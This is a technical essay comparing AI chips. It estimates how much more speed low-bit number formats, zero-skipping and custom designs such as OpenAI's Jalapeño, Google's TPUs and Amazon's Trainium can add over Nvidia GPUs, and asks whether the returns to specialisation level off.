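The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine of twelve tests, often narrowly. It also had the advantage of about 2.6 times as much training computation, because it was larger and every model was trained on 150 billion tokens. That is only about five tokens per weight, whereas Llama-3-8B was trained on roughly 2,000. Kumar and colleagues found that the more data a model is trained on, the more rounding after training harms it. Training with simulated rounding reduces that harm, but the experiment doesn't show whether 1-bit weights would perform as well in a heavily trained model.

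The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in memory. For a single user, the 12-billion-weight model produced 79 tokens per second with 4.25-bit weights and 120 with 1.25-bit weights, so shrinking the weights by a factor of 3.4 made it only 1.5 times as fast. Unpacking the weights in software accounts for some of the shortfall, and direct hardware support for such formats, as in Maia 300, should reduce it. With more users per step, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In tests of the matrix multiplications alone, narrow weights gave no speedup once the batch size reached 256.

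Around 2019, The Next Platform reported that Dally expected inference to move to 4 bits but not much lower, because accuracy began to suffer appreciably. He has been right about arithmetic so far, since 4 bits is still the narrowest format listed for Rubin, but the results of Maskey and colleagues suggest he was too cautious about storage. By 2026 he had changed his mind and mentioned codes that average less than one bit per value. Such codes would reduce memory traffic, but the chip would still have to unpack them before multiplying.

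### Skipping zeros

Zeros scattered at random through a matrix are hard to exploit, because the hardware has to locate them and keep its multipliers supplied at irregular intervals. Dally says he spent four or five years on designs for this that didn't work well. Nvidia avoids both problems by requiring at least two zeros in every four weights.

Suppose four neighbouring weights are 0, 0.7, 0 and −0.4. The chip stores only 0.7 and −0.4 and their positions, second and fourth. When four inputs arrive, it uses these positions to select the second and fourth inputs, and does two multiplications instead of four. Every group takes the same time, so the multipliers finish together. Each position takes 2 bits, so with 16-bit weights the group shrinks from 64 bits to 36.

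Few models get the full doubling. The developer has to prune the model and retrain it, and the pattern removes two weights from every group even when three or four of them matter. Dally has said that developers can prune 60 to 90 per cent of some older networks without losing accuracy, but in those cases they could choose which weights to remove. Much of the attention computation doesn't benefit, because it multiplies values that the model computes as it runs, and developers can't prune those in advance. When memory reads limit the speed of decode, halving the arithmetic saves no time, although the compressed weights are quicker to read. Nvidia itself released Nemotron 3 Ultra in 16-bit and 4-bit versions, but not in a version pruned to this pattern.

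Nvidia no longer promises that skipping zeros will double 4-bit speed on its recent chips either. The table's per-GPU speeds for the GB200 and GB300 are calculated from Nvidia's published rack totals. For Rubin, the table uses the 4-bit training speed as the speed without skipping.

| GPU | 4-bit peak, trillion operations per second | With skipped zeros | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 2.0 |
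| GB300 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 1.3 |
| Rubin | 35,000 | 50,000 | 1.4 |

Nvidia's GB300 raised the speed available to every model by half but left the speed that depends on skipping zeros unchanged. Nvidia says a feature called "adaptive compression" makes 4-bit inference faster on Rubin, and ServeTheHome reports that the company now pairs structured sparsity with compression designed to preserve accuracy. If this works on unpruned models, many more models will benefit, though the gain is at most 43 per cent.

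Mixture-of-experts models also skip work, but they do it in software. Each layer of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* has 512 expert blocks and uses 22 of them for each token. The model therefore uses only 55 billion of its 550 billion weights for each token, and does about a tenth of the arithmetic it would do with all of them. Any chip with enough memory can skip this work, so the saving doesn't count as a hardware improvement.

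### How large a factor remains

The clearest remaining gain is in training, because 8-bit training is now common and 4-bit training is not. If 15 per cent of the work stays in 16 bits, moving the rest from 8 bits to 4 would make a run 1.6 times as fast on a GB200 and twice as fast on a GB300, assuming arithmetic took up all the running time. The Dory result suggests that small models would gain far less. Going below 4 bits looks unpromising for training. A 2-bit chip might have twice the peak speed, but *QuEST* suggests that the model would have to grow enough to cancel the gain.

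In inference, cutting weights from 4.25 bits to 1.25 could speed up decode by at most 3.4 times, though Maskey and colleagues measured a speedup of only 1.5 times. Where arithmetic is the limit, skipping zeros gives a speedup of 1.3 to 1.4 times on the newest chips, or 2 times if a future chip restores the full doubling. The two gains don't simply multiply, because smaller weights mainly reduce memory traffic and skipping zeros mainly reduces arithmetic.

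The remaining gain is therefore plausibly a factor of between just over 1 and about 4, with 2 as a central guess. It would be at the low end if 4 bits proves to be the minimum, conversion overhead cancels most of the gain in training, and few models can use the sparsity hardware. A factor of 4 would require full doublings from both 4-bit training and skipped zeros, or 1-bit storage that works almost perfectly for models with few users per step. Price-performance has doubled about every two and a half years over the long run, so at that pace a factor of 2 equals two and a half years of progress and a factor of 4 equals five.

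## How much better is a custom chip than a GPU?

OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs on three language models. But Blackwell uses an older manufacturing node and older memory. Nvidia's Rubin uses the same node and memory type as Jalapeño, and its lower-power version has about the same peak arithmetic per watt as Jalapeño. Custom chips have a clearer lead in computing per dollar, but much of that lead comes from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin.

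### What an instruction costs

Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, puts the energy overhead of an instruction (fetching it, decoding it and collecting the numbers it needs) at 30 picojoules on a 45-nanometre chip. The overhead is the same whether the instruction does one multiplication or dozens.

| Instruction | Arithmetic, picojoules | Overhead, picojoules | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Most that removing it could gain |
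|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-and-add | 1.5 | 30 | 2,000% | 21× |
| Four at once | 6 | 30 | 500% | 6× |
| 16-bit matrix instruction (tensor core) | 110 | 30 | 27% | 1.27× |
| 8-bit matrix instruction (tensor core) | 160 | 30 | 19% | 1.19× |

The last column is the total energy divided by the energy for arithmetic alone. Dally's slide gives the overhead as 22 and 16 per cent for the two matrix instructions, which would put the limits at 1.22 and 1.16. The table's figures are higher because they are based on the overhead (30) divided by the arithmetic energy (110 and 160). His percentages are close to the overhead's share of the total energy.

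A circuit that needed no instructions could use up to 21 times less energy than a GPU that multiplies numbers one pair at a time, but at most 1.27 times less than a GPU with tensor cores. Newer tensor cores do more work per instruction, which lowers the limit to 1.11, based on Dally's 2026 estimate of 11 per cent overhead.

This limit counts only the energy used by instructions and the arithmetic they trigger, not the energy for moving data through the rest of the chip, which can be much larger. At 45 nanometres, reading a 32-bit number takes about 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit, 50 from a large on-chip memory and 640 from external memory. AI chips use less energy than that to read their in-package memory, but still far more than a multiplication takes.

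Suppose a GPU uses 40 per cent of its power for arithmetic, and instruction overhead adds 11 per cent to that arithmetic power. Eliminating the overhead would save only about 4 per cent of the chip's total power. Halving the energy used for everything other than arithmetic and instructions would let the chip do almost 1.4 times as much work per joule. A custom chip therefore has more to gain from a better memory layout than from simpler instructions. On one of Nvidia's research designs, engineers improved energy efficiency by 43 per cent on an image-recognition network just by changing the order in which data moved through the memories.

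A custom chip can also leave out the circuits that a GPU needs for graphics or scientific computing. This mostly saves silicon, since idle circuits use little power. Arithmetic units that sit idle for lack of data waste money and leakage current, so keeping them busy can be worth more than any saving in the table.

A custom chip could also use different arithmetic. If it stores numbers as logarithms, it can multiply them by adding, which takes a much smaller circuit. Dally (2021), in *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators*, estimates that a multiply-and-add on 6-bit logarithms would use about a sixth of the energy of one on 8-bit integers, not counting the energy needed to convert the results back. But Nvidia could build this into a GPU as easily as a rival could build it into a custom chip, and Dally expects whatever works in accelerators to end up in GPUs.

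### How a systolic array saves data movement

The grid of multipliers in Google's TPU is a systolic array. Each cell holds one weight. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right per clock cycle, while partial sums move down. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its weight and adds the product to the sum from above.

For example, a grid might hold the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. The input 5 enters the top row, and the input 6 enters the bottom row one cycle later.

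| Cycle | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 | |
| 3 | | | | 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 |

The answers, 23 and 34, come out at the bottom. The chip reads each input from memory once but uses it twice, and it never writes the partial sums to memory. The next pair of inputs can follow one cycle behind, so a long stream of inputs keeps every cell busy.

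A larger grid saves more energy because each input is used in more multiplications. In a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each input is used in 256. By Dally's figures, reading a number from a large on-chip memory takes over 30 times the energy of a 16-bit multiply-and-add, but divided among 256 multiplications, that energy comes to only about 0.2 picojoules each.

A large grid wastes capacity when the matrices don't fill it, because the compiler pads them with zeros and the cells that multiply those zeros do no useful work. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives two examples from attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens. Llama 3 8B splits this work into pieces 128 numbers wide, which limits a 256-wide grid to half its peak speed. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses pieces 64 wide, which limits the same grid to a quarter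 of its peak. GPU tensor cores work on smaller blocks and run both widths at close to full speed.

Designers of GPUs and custom chips have since borrowed from each other. Rubin has a mode in which a tensor core holds compressed weights in place and applies them to one block of inputs after another, much as a systolic array does. Google's recent TPUs have separate units called SparseCores for irregular data movement, which the matrix grid handles badly. Jalapeño combines a systolic array that accepts small matrices with cores that have caches and can reorder their instructions, features CPUs have had for decades.

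### The first TPU's lead

Die for die, Google's first TPU was about 29 times as fast as a contemporary Intel server processor and roughly 15 times as fast as Nvidia's K80 GPU. It did about 80 times as much work per watt as the Intel processor, excluding the host computer's power.

Those numbers are a poor guide to what a custom chip can gain today. The TPU had a matrix unit and used 8-bit integers, while the K80 had no matrix unit and no fast 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has since added both to its GPUs. The first row of the instruction table shows how much a GPU lost by not having matrix instructions, and the two tensor core rows show that little of that loss remains.

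### Jalapeño against Blackwell

OpenAI developed the Jalapeño chip with Broadcom for inference only. It has one large compute die and 216 gigabytes of HBM4. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, the cores are grouped into 64 slices, each with its own portion of memory. Software stores weights and KV caches in the slice that will use them, so most reads travel a short distance. One fast network combines results from different slices, and a second, deliberately weaker network carries everything else. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* places the chip in the same broad family as the TPU, because its weights stay in place while inputs move past them.

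OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, and none of the chips compared used speculative decoding. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) counts prompt and answer tokens together and divides the total by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. The last two columns below are calculated from these ratings and the chips' published speeds.

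| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kW | Nvidia, tokens per second per kW | Jalapeño's lead per kW | Same, per package | Same, in peak 4-bit speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9× | 1.1× | 2.3× |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7× | 0.8× | 1.8× |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5× | 0.8× | 1.8× |

The GB300 is still 20 per cent faster per package than Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 and 30 per cent faster on Kimi K2.5. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* also reports that the GB300 leads per package. OpenAI argues that it is better to compare chips by power, which is true for a company whose data centres are short of electricity.

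At maximum throughput, Jalapeño used slightly less of its theoretical peak than the Nvidia chips did. On all three models, its measured lead is smaller than its lead in peak 4-bit speed per watt. OpenAI (2026) had said when it announced the chip in June that the design would come much closer to its peak than existing chips do. Jalapeño's advantage in this test comes from its higher peak arithmetic speed per watt. Its bandwidth per watt is almost four times the GB300's, but that matters less here because eight-ninths of the tokens are in prompts, and reading prompts depends mainly on arithmetic.

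Part of Jalapeño's extra arithmetic comes from its newer node. TSMC makes Jalapeño on N3P, a slightly improved N3E, and Blackwell on 4NP, a refined N5. Going from N5 to N3E cuts power by 30 per cent at the same speed, which gives 1.43 times as much work per joule. If Blackwell gained that much from a move to N3P, Jalapeño's leads would shrink from 1.9, 1.7 and 1.5 times to about 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 times.

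That adjustment is probably too large, because the new node saves power in logic but not in memory or the links between chips, and 4NP is already better than plain N5. If logic used two-thirds of Blackwell's power, the new node would raise Blackwell's efficiency by a factor of 1.25, and Jalapeño would still lead by factors of about 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2. Some of that remaining lead would come from newer memory.

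Jalapeño's advantage also depends on the number format. It does 3,400 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a quarter of its 4-bit speed. The GB300 does about 5,000 trillion, a third of its 4-bit speed, not counting operations skipped because a number is zero. In 8 bits, Jalapeño's peak speed per watt is only 1.36 times the GB300's, about what the node alone might provide. OpenAI put more of its silicon into 4-bit arithmetic, which suits inference but would be a risk on a chip that also had to train models.

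### When each user wants a fast answer

Jalapeño's lead is larger when the operator prioritizes speed for each user. On DeepSeek R1, it can produce 700 tokens per second for one user, compared with 169 for the GB300. On Kimi K2.5, the figures are 694 and 182, and on GPT-OSS, they are 1,459 for Jalapeño and 535 for the GB200. With so few users, memory bandwidth and fixed delays limit speed, and OpenAI designed the chip to ease both limits.

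OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño delivers 104 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1. This was measured at 169 tokens per second per user, the fastest the GB300 could run in the test. At that speed, the Nvidia system can serve very few users with each read of the weights, while Jalapeño can still serve a large batch. Any chip that can run slightly faster than its rival will show a very large ratio when the two are compared at the rival's top speed.

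The limit depends on the software. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that the GB300 reaches 300 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek R1 with speculative decoding. That would cut Jalapeño's single-user speed lead from 4.1-fold to about 2.3-fold, although Jalapeño should also get faster once OpenAI adds speculative decoding.

Nvidia's own comparisons have the same problem. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises a thirtyfold gain for its Rubin system. But Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin did about twice as much work per megawatt as the GB300 at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as much at 200. Even the twofold gain is slightly larger than Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell at maximum throughput, so one GPU generation can bring about as large a gain as switching to a custom chip.

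### Jalapeño against Rubin

Rubin is the fairer comparison because it also uses N3P and HBM4. Its rated power depends on the version. The figures below come from the chips' specifications, and sources differ on Rubin's bandwidth.

| | GB300 | Jalapeño | Rubin, 1,800 W | Rubin, 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Peak 4-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 15,000 | 13,400 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
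| Trillion operations per joule | 10.7 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 15.2 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 8 | 15.4 | 19–22 | 19–22 |
| Bandwidth per watt, GB/s | 6 | 22 | 11–12 | 8–10 |

Jalapeño only matches the 1,800-watt Rubin in peak arithmetic per watt and beats the 2,300-watt version by 26 per cent, which is consistent with the small gain expected from the instruction table. It has about twice Rubin's bandwidth per watt because OpenAI fitted more memory to each compute die, though both companies buy the same type. Judging by their capacities, Jalapeño has six memory stacks for one compute die, while Rubin has eight for two. Nvidia could build a GPU with Jalapeño's ratio of memory stacks to compute dies, much as Microsoft changed the ratio between Maia 200 and Maia 300.

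These ratios suggest a lead of 0 to 25% on work that depends on arithmetic, and about twofold on work that depends on bandwidth. The benchmark results in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) are consistent with this. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin, and about as many per dollar.

Jalapeño did this without speculative decoding, while the Rubin results include it. Shan and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five, so adding it could widen Jalapeño's lead a lot, though the gain should be smaller with large batches. Rubin could also improve, since its figures came from an engineering sample with early software. Production versions of Jalapeño should do about 25 per cent more work per watt than the chips in the test.

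The tests leave out long conversations with many turns, which is how coding agents use a model. These conversations put more strain on the software that stores and reuses KV caches, and a system that handles single questions well may do worse on them. The comparison is also slightly early for Jalapeño, because OpenAI will make most of its first large batch of chips in late 2027, while Nvidia has already begun shipping Rubin systems.

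A chip's rated power also excludes much of the power a data centre has to supply to run it. A Jalapeño rack and its host computers draw about 160 kilowatts for 128 chips, or 1,250 watts per chip, nearly twice the chip's rating. Shan and colleagues include this extra power in their comparison with Rubin, but OpenAI's comparison with Blackwell excludes it.

### TPUs and Trainium against Blackwell

Google's seventh TPU, Ironwood, is a useful chip to compare with Blackwell GPUs because its peak 8-bit speed and power draw are, according to XPU.pub, close to theirs. Ibarra and colleagues ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, in 8 bits on Ironwood and on two Blackwell GPUs. The rows marked "implied" below are calculated from their other results.

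| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Tokens per dollar at that speed, relative to Ironwood | 1 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Cost per chip-hour (implied) | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Tokens per chip at that speed, relative to Ironwood (implied) | 1 | 1.17 | 1.22 |

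At the slower speed, Ironwood does 5 per cent more work per chip than either GPU, but 50 per cent more per dollar than the B200 and 96 per cent more per dollar than the B300. Almost all of the per-dollar advantage comes from its lower hourly cost. At 100 tokens per second per user, both GPUs do more work per chip than Ironwood, which is cheaper per unit of work only because it costs less per hour.

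Testing in 8 bits favours Ironwood, which has no 4-bit arithmetic. It puts the B300 at the greatest disadvantage, because much of that chip's improvement over the B200 is in 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's chips still lead when they run models in 4 bits, at some loss of quality. At the highest throughput, users also wait longer for the first token on Ironwood, 5.4 seconds on average compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

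The work a chip does per dollar also depends on the rack around it. Nvidia's GB300 rack can split its 72 GPUs into one group that processes prompts and another that generates answers. Split this way, it does about 30 per cent more work per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, even when Ironwood is priced at Google's internal cost. Google has long used the same technique for its own models but is still adapting it for outside customers.

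Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* claims that Google's newer chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference, do up to twice as much work per watt as Ironwood. Google's *Ironwood* claimed the same gain for that chip over the previous generation. Rubin's gain over the GB300 at ordinary speeds is also about twofold, so TPUs do not seem to be improving faster than GPUs.

Google also says that TPU 8t offers 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar, All About Circuits reports. Much of that gain probably comes from a narrower number format. A full system of 9,600 TPU 8t chips does 121 million trillion 4-bit operations per second, or 12,600 trillion per chip. An Ironwood chip does about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The ratio between the chips is 2.7, the same as Google's figure, but after adjusting for bit width, TPU 8t is only about 1.4 times as fast. Rubin's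 peak speed is almost three times TPU 8t's, as Tom's Hardware also reports, though Rubin's package may draw far more power.

Amazon's record is shorter. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's current chip, Trainium3, gives more inference performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on the InferenceX benchmark. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* reports that Amazon promises ten times Trainium3's 4-bit speed, five times its bandwidth and twice its energy efficiency for Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027. If the efficiency figure described peak 4-bit arithmetic, Trainium4 would draw five times as much power as Trainium3. Amazon therefore probably measures efficiency on something broader, so the twofold gain is a better guide to the improvement than the other two figures.

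Head Topics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* calculates that Trainium4 will peak at 25,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. That is 71 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's Rubin when Rubin isn't skipping zeros, though Trainium4 has about 1.27 times Rubin's bandwidth. By the time Trainium4 ships, it will compete with Rubin's successor.

### Better engineering or a lower price?

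Epoch AI's ratings of individual chips seem to show a much larger gap. At the end of 2025, Epoch rated Google's TPU v6e at 5.88 in peak performance per dollar and Nvidia's GB300 at 2.33, with an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 counting as 1. By that measure, the TPU is 2.5 times as good as the GB300.

But Epoch's prices for Nvidia's GPUs include Nvidia's profit margin, while its prices for Google's and Amazon's chips include no margin for those companies. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, so its production costs are about 25 cents per dollar of sales. Priced at cost, the same GPU would give about four times as much performance per dollar.

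| Chip | Epoch's rating | What the price includes | Rating with Nvidia's chips at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | 5.88 | Manufacturing partner's margin | 5.88 |
| Trainium2 | 4.38 | Manufacturing partner's margin | 4.38 |
| GB300 | 2.33 | Nvidia's margin | 9.3 |
| GB200 | 1.76 | Nvidia's margin | 7.0 |
| H100 | 1.00 | Nvidia's margin | 4.0 |

Nvidia's margin is therefore more than enough to explain the gap. Removing a margin of even 60 per cent from the price would bring the GB300 level with the TPU v6e. If sold at cost, the GB200, which reached buyers at about the same time as the TPU v6e, would also be slightly ahead of it.

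This doesn't prove that Nvidia's chips are better engineered. The GB300's 4-bit speed raises its Epoch score. At 16 bits the score is a third lower, which would reduce 9.3 to about 6.2, close to the TPU's 5.88. Google's price also includes a margin for its manufacturing partner. With both chips priced at production cost, the TPU would exceed even 9.3 if that margin were above about 37 per cent.

The 75 per cent figure covers all of Nvidia's business, including network equipment and complete systems, so the company's margin on a single GPU could be higher or lower. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of its 2027 financial year. Neither price includes the full cost of designing the chip, which a company with modest sales has to spread over fewer units. All of Epoch's ratings use peak speeds.

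Google saves money whatever the source of the saving, and outside customers now get much of the benefit. In the Ironwood test, Ibarra and colleagues put Google's own cost at $1.03 per chip-hour. The cost for a company that buys the chips works out to $1.21, which is 17 per cent more but well below the B200's $1.73. Xie and colleagues report that Amazon plans to sell Trainium chips to outside buyers in 2027. Those sales should put more pressure on Nvidia's prices.

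So far, the companies with custom chips have kept buying GPUs. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that Amazon intends to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. OpenAI will keep using Nvidia's GPUs for training and inference. Demand exceeds what any one supplier can make, and many of Amazon's customers want to run software written for Nvidia's chips.

Cutting the profit margin can also improve computing per dollar only once. If Nvidia sold its GPUs at cost, buyers would get four times as much peak performance for the same money, but any further gain would have to come from better design or manufacturing. A lower price would not help an operator limited by electricity.

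## Do the returns to specialisation run out?

A designer can lay out a fixed computation on a fixed number of transistors in only a limited number of ways. In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued that specialised chips would therefore stop improving soon after transistors did. They also found that most of the progress in such chips up to then had come from better transistors, and this finding has held up better than their forecast.

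### Dividing out the transistors

Suppose a new chip runs a program six times as fast as an old one. It has three times as many transistors, and each switches 1.5 times as fast, so the transistors alone should have made it 4.5 times as fast. The remaining factor of 1.33 is what Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the chip specialisation return:

chip specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the chip's transistors

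The return covers everything except the silicon, including the algorithm, the software, the type of chip and the arrangement of its circuits. A return of 1 means designers used the new transistors exactly as well as the old ones.

Estimating the gain expected from the transistors takes a model. Fuchs and Wentzlaff fitted theirs to the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Its inputs are the node, the die area, the clock speed and the power limit. Where a manufacturer doesn't publish a transistor count, they estimate it from the area in square millimetres and the node in nanometres:

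transistors = 4.99 billion × (area ÷ node²)^0.877

For an 800-square-millimetre die at 5 nanometres, this gives about 104 billion transistors. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the area gives only 1.84 times as many.

A separate set of curves estimates how many of those transistors can switch within the power limit. On the newest nodes in the model, doubling the power lets only about a third more transistors switch. At 800 watts and 1 GHz, the 5-nanometre chip could use about 30 per cent of its transistors, which would cut its expected speed from about 1,000 times that of a small 45-nanometre chip to about 300 times.

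### Miners, decoders, games and neural networks

| Chips | Gain in speed | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Custom Bitcoin miners, per unit of area | 510× | 1.7× |
| Custom video decoders | up to 64× | below 1 for the fastest |
| GPUs running games | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6× |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 9–24× | up to 6× |

A Bitcoin miner repeatedly computes one fixed function, SHA-256. In under four years, the performance of custom miners per square millimetre of chip rose 510-fold, and better transistors account for a factor of 307. The return to specialisation, which is the part of the gain that better transistors don't explain, didn't improve in the last two years of the data. The only notable improvement to the algorithm was a one-off gain of 20 per cent.

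The bigger gain had come earlier, when miners switched to custom chips. The best custom miner was about 600,000 times as fast per square millimetre as a CPU and about 600 times as fast as the weakest custom miner, so the weakest was already about 1,000 times as fast as the CPU.

The video decoders are a dozen published designs from 2006 to 2017. One of the fastest had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest and used a much newer node, but the model estimates that it should have been even faster. Energy efficiency rose by up to 34-fold, again with no gain in the return to specialisation.

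Fuchs and Wentzlaff used results from 24 games to measure the return to specialisation in graphics chips. The return usually fell when manufacturers moved to a new node, then recovered as they refined their designs on it. It did not improve over the whole period. The 16-nanometre Pascal GPUs had about the same return as the 65-nanometre Tesla ones.

Neural networks were the exception. The FPGAs in the study came from two neighbouring nodes, so better transistors could explain only part of the gain. Researchers were still finding better ways to do the arithmetic, such as the Winograd transform, which rearranges the calculation so that small image filters need fewer multiplications. But the fastest designs led because they used more of the chip, not because their return was higher. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return to level off as the field matured.

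### Why returns level off

In these cases, a new type of chip brings one large jump, and later gains depend on better transistors, because a designer can remove the instruction overhead only once. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue that simple, stable and highly parallel computations are the best candidates for a custom chip, but that those same properties mean designers soon run out of ways to improve the chip.

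The theoretical argument represents a computation as a graph of operations, with arrows showing which results each one needs. The longest chain of arrows sets the minimum number of steps, and the widest stage sets how many arithmetic units can be useful at once. A designer could avoid these limits by storing every possible answer in a table, but the number of entries doubles with each extra bit of input. A table for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs 256 entries, and one for two 16-bit numbers needs over 4 billion.

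AI is far from the limit on parallel work, since all the multiplications in a large matrix product could happen at once. But using that parallelism requires more arithmetic units, and therefore more transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also simulated chips for 16 computations, from encryption to sorting, on nodes from 45 to 5 nanometres. Most of the extra speed came from running more units in parallel, and most of the energy saving came from better transistors, so both gains depended on manufacturing.

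### Where the wall was supposed to be

To project the limits, Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last node, as an industry roadmap then suggested. They fitted curves to the best chips in each field and extended them to the capability of a 5-nanometre chip. Performance grows in proportion to the transistors' capability in the optimistic projection, and with the logarithm of that capability in the pessimistic one.

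| Chips | Further gain in speed | Further gain in work per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Video decoders | 3–130× | 1.2–14× |
| GPU graphics | 1.4–2.5× | 1.4–1.7× |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | 2.1–3.4× | 2.7–3.5× |
| Bitcoin miners | 2–20× | 1.4–5× |

A range of 3 to 130 mostly reflects the choice of curve.

The 5-nanometre assumption was wrong, but the error doesn't change the conclusion much. By TSMC's figures, N2P logic does about 2.2 times as much work per joule as N5 logic and is 1.9 times as dense, which would move the wall by roughly a factor of two. The transistor formula doesn't work past 5 nanometres, because it treats the node's name as a length. Putting in 2 instead of 5 gives five times as many transistors, whereas TSMC's mixed chip became only about 1.5 times as dense.

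The projection for neural networks looks much less accurate. Its upper end was 4.6 trillion operations per second and 112 billion operations per joule. Google's first TPU had a peak of 92 trillion operations per second in 2015, four years before the study came out. The H100's peak 16-bit speed is over 200 times the projected speed, and its peak efficiency is about 12 times the projected efficiency.

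This isn't quite a fair test, because the projection was for FPGAs running real networks at 400 MHz and 150 watts, while the figures for the TPU and H100 are peak speeds. Fuchs and Wentzlaff knew about the TPU and used it as an example of good specialisation. But a limit for FPGAs doesn't apply to every chip that can do the same computation, and moving neural networks from FPGAs to chips with large matrix units was the kind of jump their own study had described. Their power limits were also too low to apply to today's hardware, since they allowed a GPU 345 watts and a GB300 draws 1,400.

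### How much credit does the silicon deserve?

Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute most of the progress to transistors, while Dally credits manufacturing with only 2.5-fold of Nvidia's thousandfold gain. They differ mainly in how they treat extra transistors. If a new node lets Nvidia fit twice as many multipliers on a chip, and the chip then does twice the work for twice the power, Fuchs and Wentzlaff would count the whole doubling of speed as a gain from transistors. Dally would give the node no credit, because he measures performance per watt, which hasn't changed. He notes in his 2023 slides that massive parallelism gives performance but not efficiency.

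The facts underlying Dally's and Epoch's figures agree fairly well. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally said that the spacing of the metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold between the 28- and 4-nanometre processes, close to the threefold gain he attributes to manufacturing. But a threefold shrink in both length and width fits up to nine times as many circuits into the same area. With larger dies as well, this is close to the elevenfold growth in transistors per chip that Epoch's trend implies for a decade.

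Google's first TPU allows a rough check that doesn't depend on a model. It was a 28-nanometre chip, like Nvidia's K20X, but it already had 8-bit arithmetic and a large matrix unit, and its peak throughput was 23 times the K20X's. The H100's 8-bit peak is 21 times the TPU's, or 42 times when it skips zeros. That makes the H100's peak about 1,000 times the K20X's.

The 21-fold step is an upper estimate of silicon's contribution, since it also includes gains from higher power and some design improvements. The chips also differ in size, which makes the split less exact. The table compares the three ways of dividing the thousandfold gain. The last column also removes Dally's factors of 16 for number formats and 2 for sparsity.

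| Measure of silicon's contribution | Silicon | Everything else | Everything else, without formats and sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per watt (Dally) | 2.5× | 400× | 12.5× |
| Transistors per chip | 11× | 90× | 2.8× |
| Progress since the first TPU | 21× | 47× | 1.5× |

On any of these measures, AI chips had a far higher return than mining chips, decoders or gaming GPUs. But if extra transistors count as a gain from silicon, most of that return came from using numbers with fewer bits. The remaining factor is about 1.5 to 3, similar to the return for mining chips and gaming GPUs. AI chips can use fewer bits because neural networks tolerate rounding errors, whereas a single wrong bit ruins a Bitcoin hash. Mining chips therefore never had this source of improvement, and AI chip designers have now used most of it.

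Higher power also explains some of the gain in speed. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) puts Nvidia's twelve-year improvement at 5,000-fold in speed but 1,250-fold in efficiency, so power per GPU must have risen about fourfold. Using two dies instead of one accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of two comes from each die drawing about twice as much power as before, which is not among the factors Dally lists.

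### Is deep learning a mature field yet?

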